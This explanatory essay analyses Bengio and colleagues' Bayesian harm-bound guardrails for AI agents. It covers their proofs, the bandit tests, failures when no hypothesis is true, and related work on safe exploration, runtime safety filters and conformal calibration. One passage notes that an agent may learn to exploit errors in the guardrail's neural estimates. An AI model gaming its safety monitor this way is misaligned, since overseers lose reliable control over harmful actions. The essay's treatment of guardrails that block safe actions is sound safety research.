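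The probability that a positive supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating W_t as the price of a stock. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, one could buy the stock, sell it if it reached that price, and profit on average. This is impossible because the stock's price never rises on average.

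W_t starts at 1/w₀, so with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/(δw₀) forever. In that case, the true theory's weight stays above δw₀, and therefore above α. Since the sum in the definition of I^α is at most one, the true theory is always in the set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true one.

This proof uses realizability twice. The prior weight w₀ has to be positive, because otherwise 1/(δw₀) is infinite, and the cancellation requires the data to come from one of the theories.

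The bound can hold even when the correct model does not have the most posterior weight. In the delivery robot example, the true injury rate was 1 in 1,000, and the two models gave 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Suppose a third model gives the correct rate, and all three have equal prior weights. After 1,000 trips without an injury, the correct model has 29% of the weight, and the averaged forecast is about 1 in 2,800. With δ = 0.05 and α just below 0.0167, the set contains the correct model and the low-risk one, so the bound is exactly 1 in 1,000.

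A small cutoff can also help prevent tampering with the way people record harm. Suppose one theory counts harm when it occurs, and another counts it when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so learning cannot favor the first. But with α small enough, both are likely to stay in the set. If the first theory treats tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can block the initial attempt. This matters because after a successful attempt, the false readings would count against the theory that is right about harm.

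### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with uncertain rewards. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where its list and a hidden list of the same length both had a one, and each reward also included normal noise with variance 1. The agent's hypotheses were the 1,024 possible hidden lists, and it started with equal belief in all of them.

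If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many random setups. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the agent favored arms with higher expected rewards. A guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated chance of exploding exceeded a limit C. The episode also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

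Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results were as follows:

- A guardrail that knew the true probabilities had almost no deaths when C was small, but many at C = 0.1. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.
- A guardrail that used the posterior average had no deaths when C was small. With a larger C it died often, and generally earned less than the one that knew the truth.
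- With α near 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected anything, so deaths were frequent. The extra risk raised rewards up to a point, until early deaths began to cost more than it gained.
- With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. The guardrail designed for independent data was similarly cautious.

With intermediate values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The set's maximum can be lower than the average because it ignores every hypothesis below the cutoff. Suppose the earlier hypotheses with weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 40% and 90%. With α = 0.1, the highest estimate in the set is 1%, while the average over all four is 4.9%.

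When the agent chose arms at random, the plausible set with larger values of α overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, among actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall rate of overestimates came from safer actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

The theorem applies only at the cautious end of the range of α. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Before the first step, the set therefore contains every hypothesis, including a hidden list of ten ones. The threshold is about 4.1, so an arm with five ones has an average explosion risk of 14% but a worst-case risk of 81%. Even at C = 0.1, only arms with two ones or fewer pass, and in about 57% of episodes no arm passes. At C = 0.01, the guardrail ends about 90% of episodes before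 the agent acts.

This is a severe limitation because a realistic world model would have far more than 1,024 hypotheses. The truth would then probably have a much smaller prior weight, and α would have to shrink in proportion. The paper's other bound for dependent data avoids the cutoff but is no more practical. It takes the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm and divides it by δw₀, which here means multiplying by 20,480. The result is often above one, which makes the bound uninformative.

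### What a working guardrail would still need

The first open problem in the paper, which Bengio and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2025, is how to limit this overcaution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For instance, if the central bank never pegs its currency, the hypothesis that attacks are common would stay in its plausible set indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. That seems promising for ordinary tasks, but it helps less with actions that no mentor has tried.

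The posterior over rich theories is also very hard to calculate, and the guardrail must search it for a cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both quickly. They also hope to replace complete theories of the world with partial ones, like the short stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. Someone must also turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. If the description is ambiguous, the guardrail could keep several interpretations in its posterior.

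Approximation is probably the most dangerous of these steps, because the proof assumes exact posterior weights. If a neural network gives the true theory too little weight, the theory can drop out of the set even though the theorem's conditions hold. The agent may also learn to exploit errors in the network's estimates.

One of the paper's co-authors anticipated a more basic objection in a forum post sharing Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024). The results assume a "Bayesian oracle" that can calculate both the posterior and the probability of harm, and building that oracle may be the hard part. The co-author agreed with this objection and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" more than a formal proof of safety. Bengio argues that neural estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, so safety could improve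 along with capability. But more computing power makes the posterior more accurate only for the theories it already contains.

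## What the harm bounds are worth when no hypothesis is true (2024 to the present)

Bengio and colleagues remark that, for independent data, their result about the posterior "can be adapted to more general scenarios" in which the true theory is missing from the guardrail's list. The adapted result replaces the true theory with the "theories with minimum relative entropy" to it, meaning those closest in KL divergence. This is right for a finite list but can fail for an infinite one, as Grünwald and Langford's classification example showed.

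Even when the substitution works, the bound covers only the harm that the closest theory predicts, which can be less than the real harm. In the delivery robot example, the guardrail would end up using the low-risk model and report a "bound" of 1 in 10,000. The true risk is ten times higher, even though the adapted theorem holds.

This gets worse when two candidates are equally close to the truth. For the fair coin with candidates at 40% and 60% heads, suppose the predicted harm from some action is 1% under the first candidate and 20% under the second. After 10,000 tosses, a guardrail that selects the candidate with the largest product of weight and predicted harm will use the 1% estimate in about 47% of datasets.

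The successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, still requires a correct model among the candidates. It also measures harm by the posterior's forecasts. If the posterior probability of a harm is 0.1% and the true probability is 2%, a predictor that reports 0.1% counts as accurate. The paper assumes that the ideal posterior would make an adequate guardrail, and acknowledges that its theorems don't settle whether that posterior detects the relevant hazards.

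*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay on the original bounds, argues that they guarantee nothing without realizability, with "no graceful degradation." That is too strong, because part of the guarantee for dependent data survives. The essay seems right to add that checking realizability would mean checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

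### A weaker guarantee

The derivation that follows is this text's own, although it reuses the method of the original proof. Suppose some hypothesis c never understates the harm from any action. It may be wrong about everything else. Suppose also that its total log-likelihood never trails the truth's by more than K. Write w_c for its prior weight, p_j(z) for the probability that hypothesis j gives to all the data so far, and p*(z) for their true probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of c is

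$$w_t(c)=\frac{w_c\,p_c(z_{1:t})}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(z_{1:t})}=w_c\cdot\frac{p_c(z_{1:t})}{p^*(z_{1:t})}\cdot\frac1{R_t},\qquad R_t=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{p_j(z_{1:t})}{p^*(z_{1:t})}$$

The middle factor is at least exp(−K) by assumption. R_t starts at 1 and is a supermartingale, for the same reason as in the original proof, so Ville's inequality keeps it below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Therefore, with that probability,

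$$w_t(c)>\delta\,e^{-K}\,w_c\quad\text{at every time }t$$

If the plausibility cutoff α is below the right-hand side, c stays in the plausible set, and the highest harm estimate in the set is at least the real probability of harm. If c is the truth, K is zero and the result is the original theorem.

K usually grows as data accumulate. If the observations are independent, each observation increases K on average by the KL divergence from the truth to c, so any fixed cutoff eventually becomes too high. K doesn't grow for a hypothesis whose errors never show up in the data, because such errors don't lower its likelihood.

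Slower learning helps. For a power posterior with η at most 1, Jensen's inequality turns the guarantee into w_c(δe^(−K))^η. Under coarsening, η shrinks as the data grow, and ηK levels off instead of growing. Suppose the cautious hypothesis fits worse than its best rival by 0.001 nats per observation (a nat is one unit of log score with natural logarithms). If the two start level, the typical odds on the cautious one are:

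| Observations | Ordinary updating | η = 0.5 | Coarsening, a = 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.29 |

### Four remedies and the safe actions they block

A lag of 0.001 nats is tiny. If a delivery robot's travel times vary with a standard deviation of one minute, a hypothesis whose forecasts are off by 2.7 seconds loses 0.001 nats per trip.

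Suppose the robot proposes a shortcut through a loading bay, where it has never been. The true chance of injuring someone there is 2%, and the guardrail blocks anything above 1%. The "relaxed" hypothesis puts the risk at 0.1% and predicts travel times exactly. The "cautious" hypothesis puts it at 5% and is off by 2.7 seconds on travel times. With equal priors and α = 0.01, the cautious hypothesis typically drops out of the plausible set after about 4,600 ordinary trips. The guardrail then allows the shortcut, because the hypothesis that put the risk above 1% was excluded for predicting travel times slightly worse.

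Setting η = 0.5 only delays this to about 9,200 trips. Coarsening with a = 1,250 prevents it, so the guardrail blocks the shortcut however many trips the robot makes. But coarsening also preserves false alarms. If twenty other hypotheses predict travel times as well as the cautious one, but each wrongly predicts danger from a different safe action, the guardrail will block all twenty actions indefinitely. Ordinary updating would have removed these hypotheses along with the cautious one.

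An ambiguity ball around each hypothesis can protect against the loading bay even after only the relaxed hypothesis is left. A KL radius just above 0.014 raises the bay's estimated risk from 0.1% to the 1% limit. The same radius also blocks every other action to which the relaxed hypothesis assigns a risk of 0.1% or more, including those for which 0.1% is correct, so it has the same effect as lowering the guardrail's limit from 1% to 0.1%. The ball needs a radius of 0.041 to contain the true risk of 2%, and then only actions with a modeled risk below about 1 in 16,000 pass.

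A richer hypothesis class could include a copy of the relaxed hypothesis that differs only in putting the loading bay at 5%. This copy fits the ordinary trips perfectly, so K stays at zero and the copy keeps its weight until someone tries the bay. This is probably the best of the four remedies, because a hypothesis about danger no longer has to predict travel times better than its rivals. But one can make such a copy for any untried action, and with a small enough cutoff, the guardrail blocks every such action until a mentor or a test provides evidence.

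Enlarging the hypothesis class until it surely contains the truth creates a different problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defends its realizability requirement by allowing hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics and code, with a prior that falls exponentially with length. If each extra bit of description halves the prior weight, a true hypothesis that is 100 bits longer than a simple rival starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. The cutoff then has to be lower by the same factor, which causes an enormous number of false alarms.

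The last remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, under which something unknown is going on and any action might be harmful. Suppose it forecasts travel times with the right average but a standard deviation of two minutes. While the ordinary hypotheses are predicting well, it loses about 0.32 nats per trip relative to them, so designers would have to set a minimum for its weight, say 1%. If trips then start taking three minutes longer than predicted, its weight will typically pass 50% within two trips.

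If the guardrail stops everything once that weight exceeds 10%, a single trip 2.9 minutes off the forecast is enough to trigger it. This happens by chance about once in 240 ordinary trips, which may be tolerable. But the catch-all doesn't help with the loading bay, because the ordinary trips are unsurprising.

### Being wrong in the safe direction

The cautious hypothesis only has to avoid underestimating the danger. Work on safe exploration, in which an agent learns by acting without ever breaking a safety constraint, has arrived at a similar condition. The usual proofs require a stronger one. For example, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves safety when every estimate is within its stated error margin, in every state and at every step.

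Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that an agent can be safe even if the truth lies outside its model's predictions. Their model maps a state x and an action u to a set f̂(x, u) of possible next states. A function G measures urgency. It is zero if the agent can stay safe forever even in the worst case, and it is higher the sooner the worst case leads to a violation. The agent acts only where G is zero. If f(x, u) is the real next state, the condition is

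$$\max_{x'\in\hat f(x,u)}\ \min_{u'}G(x',u')\ \ge\ \min_{u'}G\big(f(x,u),u'\big)$$

The worst state that the model predicts must be at least as bad as the one that occurs. (The inequality is backwards in the paper's prose but correct in its formula.) If the left side is zero, the right side is zero too, so the agent has a safe action available in the real next state, and the argument repeats from there. For example, if a model predicts that a robot will stop between one and two meters from a staircase and it stops three meters away, the model is wrong but the robot is safe, whereas the guarantee may fail if it stops half a meter away.

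This is much easier to satisfy than realizability, but it is still a claim about the real world, and nobody can confirm it from the model alone. Making it more likely to hold means making the model more pessimistic, which can greatly reduce how much the agent explores. In a simple control task, the agent needed an upper limit on how quickly outcomes can change as its state and action change. With the correct limit of 1.73, or with a limit of 1.90, it eventually explored 100% of the safe combinations of state and action. With a limit of 2.00, only 16% too high, it explored 1% of them and stopped, which is too few for the agent to be much use. In a pendulum task, it explored 52% with the default settings and 10% when the initial model was somewhat more uncertain. There were no violations in any of the tasks.

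It helps if an agent can do something other than stop when it rejects an action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far, the cost of the action and the worst-case cost of following the safe policy afterward. If the total is within budget, it takes the action; otherwise, it switches to the safe policy. A robot with such a fallback would take the long way around the loading bay and still deliver the package.

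### Correcting the model during operation

All these methods decide in advance how wrong the model might be. *When World Models Lie* measures the error as the robot works. The world model predicts a compressed description of what the cameras will see next, and the robot compares this with the description it infers from the actual images. The distance between them is the prediction error. At each step the filter

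1. adds the latest error to its record and sets a radius from the errors so far,
2. searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the state with the worst safety value,
3. hands control to a backup safety policy if that value is too low.

The radius adapts through a feedback rule called adaptive conformal inference. The target in the experiments was for errors to exceed the radius on 20% of steps. When an error exceeds the radius, the rule subtracts four percentage points from the miss rate used to set the next radius, which makes that radius larger. Otherwise, it adds one point. A cap, chosen from earlier trajectories, keeps implausible states out of the filter's calculations.

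In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Two rival filters let it crash. One checked for disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, but they all made the same error and so agreed. The other compared its safety estimates with targets computed from the same wrong model, and the two were consistent. The new filter relied on prediction error, which rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and it steered the car away in time.

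The hardware test used a robot arm that throws a tomato into a trash can with a dustpan. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, the new filter and the ensemble method both still prevented many of the failures. When the camera images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. In a simulated task of moving a globe past a vase, the ensemble method had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the model, but it often stalled without finishing, and the new filter completed more episodes.

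These are good results for a filter with a wrong model, but the theorem behind it guarantees much less. With the settings from the vase task, in at least 95% of new trajectories, the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most 0.30 plus 17 divided by the number of steps, which is 47% for 100 steps. The theorem also covers prediction errors, not accidents, and according to the paper the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The car had to be on the slippery surface before the filter could detect it. A robot in the loading bay would get a warning only if something observable went wrong before someone was hurt.

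### Calibrating harm estimates

Conformal calibration avoids the question of which hypothesis is true. It treats the guardrail's harm estimate as a mere score and uses past cases, in which people know what was harmful, to decide how high a score to allow. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate phone apps. Let L_i(τ) be 1 if the agent would have carried out a harmful action in case i with the threshold set at τ, and 0 otherwise. For a risk limit r and n past cases, the rule picks

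$$\hat\tau=\sup\Big\{\tau:\ \frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)}{n+1}\le r\Big\}$$

The extra 1 allows for the largest loss the next case could have. If the next case is exchangeable with the past ones, its expected loss equals the average over all n + 1 cases, which is at most r. *MultiRisk* (2025) explains that data points are exchangeable when they are equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful actions among them. If the score is poor, the threshold will be low and the agent will refuse many safe actions, but the bound still holds.

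The guarantee applies to the risk averaged over possible calibration sets. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from a certificate that the risk is acceptable after calibration on the particular set used. If the threshold lets through nine harmful actions, the real risk is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets. To give 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the threshold may let through only four.

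Showing that harm is rare takes a lot of data. *G-CARB* (2026), which calibrates a risk budget for agents, notes that with n cases the calculated risk is never below 1/(n + 1), even for a setting that stops everything. A limit of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 cases. The overall rate can also stay low when a rare action is dangerous. If the robot proposes the loading bay on one trip in 1,000, a 2% risk there adds only 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate.

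Exchangeability is the harder requirement for an agent. It fails if the surroundings change, or if a planner searches for actions for which the score is too low. *G-CARB* requires exchangeability only between whole episodes, so the steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, but the distribution of episodes still changes if the agent does. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the standard method also needs a setting that never raises the loss when made stricter, and many losses have no such setting. The paper instead applies the setting to the agent's policy and calibrates it with data from a policy that is already safe. The filter in *When World Models Lie* can also break exchangeability, because its interventions can produce trajectories unlike the ones used to choose its cap.

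### Finding an understated harm before it happens

Testing the model on more ordinary trips won't reveal the problem at the loading bay, because the relaxed hypothesis predicts those trips perfectly. *Towards Safe World Models* argues more generally that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, and that a model is useful for evaluating another system only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. The slippery car illustrates what happens when it isn't.

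Checking predictions of milder events works better, if the same error affects predictions of both mild and severe events. In the load example, 500 observations may include no failures, but they typically include about seven loads more than 3 standard deviations above or below the average, when the fitted normal distribution predicts 1.35. If that distribution were correct, seven or more would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such datasets, so the analyst can reject the normal tail before anything breaks. An analyst could use a robot's near misses in the same way, provided that someone records them and the model makes predictions about them.

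Another check is to look for a hypothesis that fits the existing data as well as the favored one but predicts harm from the proposed action. Finding one shows that the low estimate of harm comes from the prior or the model's assumptions, and that more data of the same kind won't help. It doesn't show that the action is dangerous. For the loading bay, such a hypothesis is easy to write down.

The remaining option is to test the action itself without exposing anyone to it. If the robot makes 150 runs through the bay with dummies in place of people and hits none of them, the result rules out a risk of 2% or more per run with 95% confidence. Confirming a much lower risk would take far more runs, and the dummies would have to behave enough like people for the result to apply to them.
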